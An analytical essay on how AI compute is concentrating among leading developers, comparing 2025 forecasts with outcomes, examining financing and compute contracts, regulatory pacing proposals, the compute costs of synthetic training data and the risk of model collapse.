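The forecasting company FutureSearch projects much less compute for smaller developers. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 0.7 GW for Thinking Machines Lab and 0.11 GW for Ineffable Intelligence, both less than OpenAI or Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The Thinking Machines figure depends mostly on how much of the 1 GW planned under its partnership with Nvidia is running by then.

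### How the 2025 forecast has fared

Enough time has passed to check Dean's numbers for 2025 and, less firmly, for 2026. The outcomes below are mostly Epoch AI's estimates.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million sold; 12 to 16 million operating |
| Growth in world compute, 2025 | 2.1× | about 3× |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e |
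| OpenAI's share, end of 2025 | 9% | 9% of chips sold; 11% to 15% of those operating |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion budgeted |

The forecast for OpenAI's compute is 9% of 18 million, where 9% is the share Dean gave the leading company for July 2025 to February 2026. The spending figures come from the forecast's section on costs and revenue. A separate table on compute use gives lower figures, $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026. OpenAI is well ahead of the forecast if measured against that table.

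Dean came close on the world total partly because an overestimate of the starting stock offset an underestimate of growth. If about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 and the stock had tripled that year, the total a year earlier was about 6.7 million, not Dean's 8.5 million. Most of the difference is in chips from before 2024. Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much new compute was installed in 2025 as in 2024, which implies about 5 million H100e for 2024, the same as Dean's figure. That leaves fewer than 2 million from earlier years, compared with Dean's 4 million.

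Dean's forecast of 40 million H100e sold in total by the end of 2026 is probably too low. If sales grow 2.5-fold this year, in line with Epoch AI's trend for quarterly sales, the total will be about 53 million.

OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, faster than the forecast average of 3.4-fold, entirely because the world's compute grew faster than forecast. OpenAI's share of chips sold rose from about 5.8% to 8.7%, the 1.5-fold rise that Dean projected. But this result relies on estimates based on OpenAI's disclosed power capacity. Estimates based on its cloud spending show its share rising only from 7.6% to 8.2%.

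The five developers' combined share is also close to the projected path. Growing from 21% to 65% at a steady rate, it would have reached 31% at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimates add up to 31% of chips sold. The exact match doesn't mean much, because Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are too uncertain.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions it had published in AI 2027. Its report, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found compute growth "mostly on pace", except possibly for the largest training run. Dean had expected a run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026. The graders' best guess, which they called extremely uncertain, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Total compute can grow on schedule even if the largest run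 doesn't. Patel says Anthropic's pre-training run for its Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, while the company had gigawatts in total.

### Differences in what counts as an H100-equivalent

Dean and Epoch AI define H100-equivalents differently, so comparisons between their figures are approximate. Dean used total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Epoch AI compares speeds on 8-bit numbers only. The two methods agree for the H100, whose score of about 15,800 is its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second multiplied by 8, but they can differ for a chip that is unusually fast at another precision.

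The totals also cover different chips. Dean counted every chip at least a quarter as efficient as the H100 and assumed that chips stay usable for about four years. Epoch AI's main figure for the end of 2025 includes everything sold by then. Its earlier count, described in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), covered chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and came to just over 15 million. Compared with that count, Dean's forecast of 18 million would have looked too high in January.

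Shares measured in gigawatts can differ even more from shares in H100e. Europe 2031 puts China's share of world AI compute at about 11.5% by power but about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. Patel's gigawatt figures are therefore only roughly comparable with Dean's shares, although the difference in units matters less for American companies that buy similar chips.

### What the forecast missed

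Dean did much worse on individual developers than on totals. Dean forecast that the ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's would grow from 1.3 at the end of 2024 to 1.8 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that it fell from 1.8 to 1.5 during 2025. Part of the error was in the starting point, because Dean credited Anthropic with 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and Epoch AI now estimates 209,000. The rest came from assuming that one company would pull ahead. The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake about the models themselves. AI 2027 put the leader's rivals three to nine months behind, but by February 2026 the AI Futures Project thought the lead among the top American companies was more like zero to two months.

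Dean projected that the share of the world's AI chips owned by Google would fall from 21% to 18% by 2027, but it had risen to about a quarter by the end of 2025.

The largest miss was xAI, which Dean expected to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates show a gain of about 410,000. Dean also assumed that xAI would keep all its chips for its own models, but its parent company, SpaceX, began renting chips to its competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, as quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX also rents chips to a smaller developer, Reflection AI, for $150 million a month, according to FutureSearch.

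Deals like these let a leading developer grow faster than new chip production alone would allow, by taking over compute that a weaker rival already has. They can also end quickly; for example, either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their agreement with 90 days' notice.

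## What could stop the leaders' share from growing?

OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the world's supply of AI chips only until they use nearly all of it. From 20%, their combined share can rise at most fivefold. If that rise took ten years, their compute would grow only about 17% faster than the world total each year.

Once the leaders run out of headroom, Epoch AI's term for the compute they don't yet use, their compute can keep quadrupling every year only if the world's does. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI would then have to more than double annually. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate spending would have to triple annually. Value for money improved faster in 2025, when newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold while the hyperscalers' capital spending rose by about 70%. Even at that rate of improvement, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold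 a year.

Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to reach perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world economic output. If spending then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass $6 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

The world's stock of compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year and spending then stays flat. If chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year, the stock grows by about 87% in the next year and 60% in the year after.

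The headroom limit also does not prevent concentration, because it takes effect only when the leaders already use most of the world's compute. Their share could stop growing earlier if other users refuse to give up their chips. Meta's recommendation systems, for example, may bring in tens of billions of dollars a year in extra revenue, so Meta has good reason to keep using its chips for them. Demand has already raised the price of renting an AI chip, which by May 2026 had risen about 30% in the year. Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

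### Borrowing against future revenue

The leading developers now order more hardware than they could buy with their own money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) is a case study of how Anthropic pays for it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026 Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt that outside investors had committed to the project.

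Most of that debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company created only for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom must then cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and is repaid last. It carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt.

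Another $15.2 billion pays for buildings at five sites. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leaders' compute. The case study shows only that investors will lend to a leading developer when a richer supplier takes on most of the risk. Just 13% of the chip debt was backed solely by Anthropic's payments and the chips' resale value. Broadcom and its partners describe the deal as the start of a programme for more than 20 GW of chips by 2028 for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. At the same cost per gigawatt, that could require nearly $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to cover the same share.

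Borrowing has also become harder since the case study. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, described capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) warns that AI debts with different structures depend on the same customer.

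The largest developers can still raise enormous sums. In late October, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Dina reported that Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

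Tight credit could increase the leaders' share. If smaller cloud companies cancel projects because they can't borrow, the world's total compute grows more slowly while OpenAI and Anthropic keep buying. The cancellations would also affect the leaders somewhat, since they rent from some of those companies.

Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter is weaker evidence of financial strain than it looks. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Compute costs did rise from 48% to 58% of revenue, largely because Anthropic was short of chips and paid extra to get them immediately.

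The next year will be a harder test of whether Anthropic can pay for its computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, mostly for computing. That is more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's revenue over the same twelve months will be about $194 billion if it keeps growing at the third quarter's pace, but only about $82 billion if growth keeps slowing, in which case the commitments would take up about 87% of revenue. Amodei has said that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay.

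### What long contracts reserve

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments come to $900.9 billion and run to 2045. About half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030. Some of the contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, while others are more flexible. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it secures space in data centres early but waits to order the chips until it knows what it needs. This ties up buildings and power that a rival might have wanted, without committing Anthropic to a particular chip.

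Part of the total may never be spent. In early November, about $214 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments was conditional or could be terminated. Some suppliers, for example, still had to find financing, buildings or regulatory approval. Anthropic's commitment to Lambda includes $34.9 billion that ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Nearly all of this uncertain spending comes after September 2027, and only about 6% of the payments due before then are conditional or terminable.

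The contract with SpaceX is much more immediate and easier to end. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the terms SpaceX published in June with those Anthropic published in October, after the companies had expanded the deal.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if it runs to the end | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
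| Either side can give notice from | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |
| Earliest possible end | November 2026 | April and May 2027 |

The October terms have two dates because they cover two agreements. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as its entire compute bill for the third quarter. The SpaceX chips probably make up a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power than the payments suggest, since short-term compute costs more. Still, Anthropic could lose some of these chips by April, well before most of its conditional capacity is due.

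SpaceX asked for the short notice period. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. A cancellable contract like this one gives Anthropic more chips while it lasts, but doesn't keep them from rivals such as SpaceX for long.

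Firm contracts can shut rivals out for a year or two, because factories and builders can't expand much faster than they already plan to. If Anthropic has reserved a chip for 2027, a smaller developer can't rent it that year. Contracts for the 2030s are much less likely to shut rivals out, because suppliers have time to build more.

The longer a compute contract runs, the more risk the buyer takes on. If chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective a year, a rival that signs three years later gets about 2.2 times as much compute for its money. If the buyer defaults, the chips it reserved can end up with its competitors. For instance, Broadcom could have Anthropic's TPUs sold if Anthropic defaulted. Suppliers may also want the capacity for themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their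 own compute needs", Forlini reported.

### Factories, power and permits

Dean expected high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to limit chip production, and Epoch AI found that in 2025 they were the limits and the supply of processors was not. Google and Amazon can't avoid these bottlenecks by designing their own chips, because those chips need the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia's.

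Data centres also need large power connections and building permits, which can take years to get. Anthropic and Fluidstack shortened the wait by working with several developers that already controlled suitable sites. The five sites in Epoch AI's case study range from 168 to 430 megawatts and total 1.43 gigawatts. Public opposition is adding to delays elsewhere, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Parekh describes.

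All these shortages slow the growth of total compute worldwide, but they reduce the leaders' share only if they hurt the leaders more than everyone else. A power shortage may do that, because OpenAI and Anthropic each want many gigawatts within a few years, while a small developer can fit into an existing data centre. Shortages of memory and packaging probably hurt the leaders less, since manufacturers tend to give priority to customers that order early and pay the most.

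Even the leaders are short of compute. Epoch AI estimates in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for model output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing only three- to fourfold. In spring 2026 OpenAI dropped its Sora video model, partly to free up compute, and Anthropic began metering its customers' use at peak hours, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). The shortage gives developers a strong reason to keep buying chips, but it also leaves them less compute for research.

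### Deliberate limits

Governments could also slow the leaders on purpose, or the leaders could slow themselves. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November he proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

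Anthropic's own measures apply only to Anthropic, so rivals can gain on it during any delay they cause. In February the AI Futures Project put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, and a six-week delay could use up most of that. A legally required wait for every leading developer would leave their order much as it was. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the September proposal. A wait would also reduce the number of model generations developers could produce in a year. If it covered the production of training data, it would also slow any compounding from synthetic data.

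*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses four other options that the AI Futures Project has set out. All four limit what a company may do with its chips but not how many it may buy, so a leader's compute share could keep rising while its research slowed.

A rule could require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, compared with half in Gan's unregulated scenario. If one developer has three million chips and another has two million, the rule would cut the difference in their capability research from 500,000 chips to 50,000, but the larger developer would still use 1.5 times as many. An exempt developer that puts half its chips into capability research would need a tenth as many chips as a regulated one to match its capability research.

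Another option is to pause research temporarily and use all compute to serve customers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's progress stopped. The paused companies would lose time but keep their advantage in chips. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can carry out its original research plan with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

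A third proposal would require developers to use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research. The developers covered by the rule would keep their ranking, but an exempt developer nine months behind the leader could do its research with a model as good as the one the leader is allowed to use.

The last of the four options is to cap the risk of catastrophe that each company may create, for example at 1% a month as judged by outside assessors. In Gan's model, this risk rises with an AI system's capability and falls with knowledge about safety. A cap would therefore slow the developer with the most capable system first, unless that developer also knew more about safety.

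## How does a developer turn compute into training data?

The compute needed to make training data depends mainly on the size of the model that generates it and on how much of the output the developer throws away.

### What a token costs

To produce one token, a model uses each of its active weights, or parameters, about once. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so the model needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters but activates only 17 billion, so it needs about 34 billion FLOP per token. Analysts sometimes convert such a model to a "dense-equivalent" size, the size of an ordinary model that would cost as much to run.

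Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, with 2 used to process the token and roughly 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a teacher with *T* active parameters generates the data, the developer keeps a fraction *f* of it, and a student with *S* active parameters trains once on the kept data.

| Step | FLOP per token kept |
|---|---|
| Generating | 2 × *T* ÷ *f* |
| Training | 6 × *S* |

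If the teacher and student are the same size and the developer keeps all the generated data, generating it takes a third as much compute as training on it. If the developer keeps one token in three, generating and training take the same amount of compute. If it keeps one in sixteen, generating takes more than five times as much compute as training.

These rules count arithmetic operations, but developers pay for chip time. Dean assumes that OpenAI gets 30% of its chips' rated speed across its whole compute budget but only about 10% when it serves customers, whose requests are hard to process in large batches. If training ran at 30% and generation at 10%, generating a token would take as much chip time as training on it, even if the developer kept every token. Data generation should do better than 10%, because no customer is waiting and the developer can run thousands of prompts together.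 Still, Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because so much of it is inference.

### Rewriting existing text

The method that uses the least compute starts from text that people have written. A model converts a web page, a scientific paper or a court opinion into a clearer explanation, an exercise or a question with an answer. The facts come from the source, so the model doesn't need to match the author's expertise.

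*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) traces how this approach developed. In 2023, Self-Instruct had a model write new tasks from a few examples or none. Later versions gave the model documents to work from, which reduced invented facts and made the tasks more varied. Model-written textbooks and exercises were also key to training some small but capable models.

Rewriting takes very little compute because a small model can do it and the developer can keep most of the output. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads a trillion tokens and writes another trillion uses about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Training a 480-billion-parameter student on the rewritten tokens takes about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or about 90 times as much. Any developer with enough compute to train the student also has enough for the rewriting, so extra chips bring little advantage in rewriting.

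### Sampling many answers

Compute matters much more when the model has to solve problems and a verifier rejects most of its attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the developer needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each correct answer. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the model solves a problem one time in a hundred, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of a correct answer and 500 give a 99% chance.

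A developer with ten times the compute can collect solutions to problems on which success is ten times rarer. If the model never solves a problem, more attempts don't help.

The verifier's mistakes also matter more on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right one time in a hundred, about half are wrong. More attempts produce more data with the same proportion of errors, so the developer needs a better verifier.

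Checking answers also takes compute. A test suite runs on ordinary processors and usually needs little. A grading model uses another 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token it reads, including those in answers it rejects.

### Cleaning up successful searches

A reasoning model often reaches an answer only after several false starts. The developer can cut the false starts from a successful attempt and train the next model on the shorter version. Gwern had this method in mind in the January 2025 comment on reasoning models. The next model learns to do directly what the earlier one found by trial and error, and it can then use its own long searches on harder problems. Dean thinks OpenAI probably also used a more organised form of search, in which the model explores several possible next steps and a grader picks the good results.

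Cleaning up searches can discard far more tokens than simple sampling does. Suppose a search takes 20,000 tokens, one search in four succeeds, and the cleaned-up solution has 1,000 tokens. The developer then generates 80,000 tokens for every 1,000 it keeps. If the teacher and student models are the same size, generating this data takes about 27 times as much compute as training on it.

The developer needs to check the edited solution again, because the cuts may have removed a necessary step. The developer may also leave in some of the false starts, since a student model trained only on perfect solutions gets no examples of noticing a mistake and correcting it.

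### Reinforcement-learning rollouts

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from data it generates itself during training. Kulikov and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times (eight in their legal and scientific experiments). Training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

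The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. With eight attempts and a 50% success rate, more than 99% of groups contain both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% do, and the compute spent on the other groups is wasted. Tasks that the model almost never fails waste compute in the same way. A developer therefore needs tasks that match its model's current ability, and new ones as the model improves.

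Each token in a rollout takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, if the developer trains once on every rollout. As the model's weights change, old rollouts resemble its current behaviour less and less, so the developer has to keep generating new ones and can't rely on a stockpile.

### Agents that design datasets

Someone has to choose the tasks for all of these methods. Kulikov and colleagues at Meta gave that job to an agent, a model that plans and carries out a series of steps. Their agent writes a training example, tests it, studies the result and tries again.

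The agent directs models in four roles. The challenger writes a question and a rubric, which is a list of weighted grading criteria. A weak solver and a strong solver each attempt the question several times, and a judge grades their answers. The weak solver is the student, the model that the data is meant to train. In the experiments, the student was Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the strong solver was the 397-billion-parameter model from the same family. Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, served as the agent, the challenger and the judge.

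The first experiment used more than 10,000 computer science papers. The agent accepted a question only if the strong solver averaged at least 65%, the weak solver averaged less than 50%, and the gap between them was at least 20 points. Questions from a simpler method, which plans each question but does not test it on the solvers, were too easy. The weak solver averaged 68% on them and the strong solver 70%. On the questions the agent accepted, the weak solver averaged 46% and the strong solver 77%. The agent's first question about a paper was usually a broad question about the paper's main ideas, and its later questions were about particular steps or numbers.

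The agent found an acceptable question for about 2,800 of the papers, taking an average of 6.6 rounds for each. A final quality check left 1,300 questions. The 2,800 accepted questions took about 18,000 rounds in total, or 14 for each question that passed the final check. The papers that never produced an acceptable question took additional rounds.

For legal documents, the simpler method instead wrote questions that were too hard. The weak solver averaged 16% and often scored zero on four or five of its five attempts, which gives reinforcement learning almost no training signal. The judge in this experiment decided whether each question was suitable for training, without fixed thresholds. On the agent's questions, the weak solver averaged 28% and its scores were more spread out.

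Kulikov and colleagues then trained copies of the student on equal numbers of examples from each method.

| Test (score out of 100) | Before training | Simpler method's data | Agent's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, easier questions | 63.0 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Computer science, harder questions | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| Legal reasoning | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics and physics | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

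The legal result is the most convincing because the questions came from an existing benchmark and GPT-5, which had no part in making the data, graded the answers. The small student beat the 397-billion-parameter model, which scored 40.4 without extra training. The computer science scores are weaker evidence because the test questions came from the same two methods as the training data, and Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and graded the answers.

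In mathematics and physics, training on the agent's data raised the student's score on the outside benchmark by only one point, compared with 0.7 points for the simpler data. Kulikov and colleagues attribute about half of the accuracy gains in this experiment to shorter reasoning. The student hit the length limit on 24% of its answers before training and 4% afterwards.

The comparison holds the number of examples constant, but the agent used far more compute to make its examples. With the same compute, the simpler method could have produced several times as many. Some evidence suggests that a larger dataset wouldn't have made up the difference. In the mathematics and physics experiment, a student trained on both datasets together, twice as much data, scored 51.2, which was 0.3 points below the student trained on the agent's data alone. The gap is small, but it fits the conclusion of Kulikov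 and colleagues that using inference compute to make better examples can help more than making a larger dataset.

They also improved the agent. A second system read records of the agent's failures, rewrote its instructions and kept each change that raised the success rate on papers set aside for testing. After 233 attempts, the share of questions that met the criteria had risen from 62% to 80%, though the criteria were somewhat looser than in the main experiment. One new instruction told the agent to reject any question that a solver could answer without reading the paper. The higher success rate means about 28% more usable questions from the same number of attempts, but it does not measure how much a student learns from them.

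Without this much filtering, agents still write most kinds of task badly. *AutoDataBench* (2026) gives an agent an existing task, such as a software engineering problem, and the record of how a target model did on it. The agent has to write a new task with a similar structure that tests the same things. The benchmark uses eight original tasks from each of three collections, and no agent scored above 20 out of 100. The results are compatible with *Autodata*, where only about one paper in eight led to a question that passed every check. An agent that usually fails can still build a useful dataset if the developer can recognise the failed attempts and pay for them.

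### A worked example from AI 2027

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 includes a guess at how OpenAI made synthetic data in 2024. He guessed that the company used 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, running an average of 50,000 H100s over the year. In his scenario, a large model, reportedly named Orion, produced 5 trillion tokens, and OpenAI kept all of them. The smaller GPT-4o produced 500 trillion, of which OpenAI kept 30 trillion.

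Dean gives Orion's size as 2 trillion dense-equivalent parameters but gives none for GPT-4o. The cost formula shows what size the forecast implies:

- Orion's tokens take 2 × 2 trillion × 5 trillion = 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Dean has Orion running on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in which he states the budget. Orion therefore uses 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of the budget.
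- That leaves 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> for GPT-4o. If it also runs on 8-bit numbers, this pays for 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- Dividing by 2 × 500 trillion tokens gives about 480 billion parameters.

Estimating from training compute gives almost the same parameter count. Dean says the 35 trillion tokens would allow about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of further training for GPT-4o. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that implies about 476 billion parameters.

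The 480 billion figure is an inference about what Dean assumed; OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's actual size. Dean's forecast is also inconsistent. He estimates that 75,000 H100s running at 10% of their rated speed could serve 800 trillion GPT-4o tokens to customers in a year, which implies a model of only about 300 billion parameters. His table of compute use puts OpenAI's total for 2024 at 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, of which 20% would be 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, twice the amount in the example. The example's figure would be right if the chips generating data ran at about 16% of their rated speed, compared with the 30% assumed in the table.

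In the example, making the data takes 2.5 times as much compute as training on it, and nearly as much as the pre-training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that Dean guessed for the same year. GPT-4o accounts for 96% of the compute used to make the data because OpenAI discards so much of its output. A token kept from Orion takes only about a quarter as much compute as one kept from GPT-4o, even though Orion is about four times as large.

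The result depends heavily on the guess that OpenAI keeps one token in sixteen. If it could keep one in four, generating the whole dataset would take about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, less than training on it.

### How much compute goes to data?

Dean's forecast also divides the leading company's compute among its main uses.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
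| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AI systems doing research | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The share of compute used for synthetic data changes little, but the amount grows greatly because the company's total compute does. In 2024, 20% of 250,000 H100e is 50,000. In early 2027, 27% of 7 million is about 1.9 million, nearly forty times as much.

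Dean counts reinforcement learning as training, although its rollouts are also model-generated data. In his figures, post-training uses 16% of all compute in 2024 and 27% in early 2027. Counting all of it as synthetic data would raise synthetic data's share of compute to 36% in 2024 and 54% in early 2027. Those are upper limits, since part of post-training compute goes to adjusting the weights. Two developers that work the same way could therefore report very different shares, depending on whether they count rollouts as training or as synthetic data.

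Estimates of actual spending are consistent with a large synthetic-data budget but don't show its size. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research compute with the cost of the final training runs for the models they released.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 10% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 23% |
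| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, combine spending from their stock market filings with estimates of the cost of each training run. Denain and Wu divided each run's FLOP by the speed they expected the chips to achieve to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The MiniMax share is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

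The rest of the money, about $4.5 billion for OpenAI, paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Dean's guess of 20% of a $5.4 billion compute bill, or $1.1 billion, would fit within that sum, but so would half or twice as much. The comparison also casts doubt on the other rows of Dean's table. He gave 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute to training runs and only 4% to experiments. Final runs cost far less than 40%, so either most of that training compute went to models that OpenAI never released, or Dean seriously underestimated the experiments.

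Company accounts show the split between research and customers more clearly. Epoch AI has compiled figures for three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for the other two.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
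| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai's share is so high largely because it had few customers, with revenue of only $27 million in those six months.

Anthropic's rapid sales growth doesn't seem to have displaced research. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of this went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion. A developer that spends this much on research could make a great deal of synthetic data if it chose to.

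Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, research carried out by AI systems used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither category corresponds to synthetic data. The first might include an agent that writes training tasks but exclude a model that answers a million fixed prompts.

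No leading developer appears to publish the share of its compute that goes to synthetic data. Open research such as *Autodata* shows how much output a developer may have to discard, but an experiment with a few thousand examples can't show how a large company divides its compute.

Vendors of data services nevertheless repeat a figure of 20% to 30%. The range matches Dean's forecast that the share will stay at about 20% until 2026, then rise, "growing to ~30% in 2027" (27% in his table). The match doesn't prove that the vendors took the figure from Dean, but there is no known measurement it could have come from instead. Unless a vendor can cite one, the figure isn't independent evidence for Dean's guess.

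## Does training on model-made data keep improving models?

A developer should spend much of its compute on synthetic data only if the data keeps making models better. The best-known reason to doubt that it will is model collapse, in which successive models get worse as they train on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found the effect in language models, image models and simple statistical models.

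Model collapse begins with the loss of rare material. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model learns that frequency perfectly. If the model then writes a million documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. A second model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on its predecessor's output. As rare material disappears and common material survives, each generation's output becomes narrower. Models also introduce errors, because they can't represent the data exactly and training is imperfect, and later generations inherit those errors.

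Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles cut the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Each later generation trained only on text from the one before, and perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

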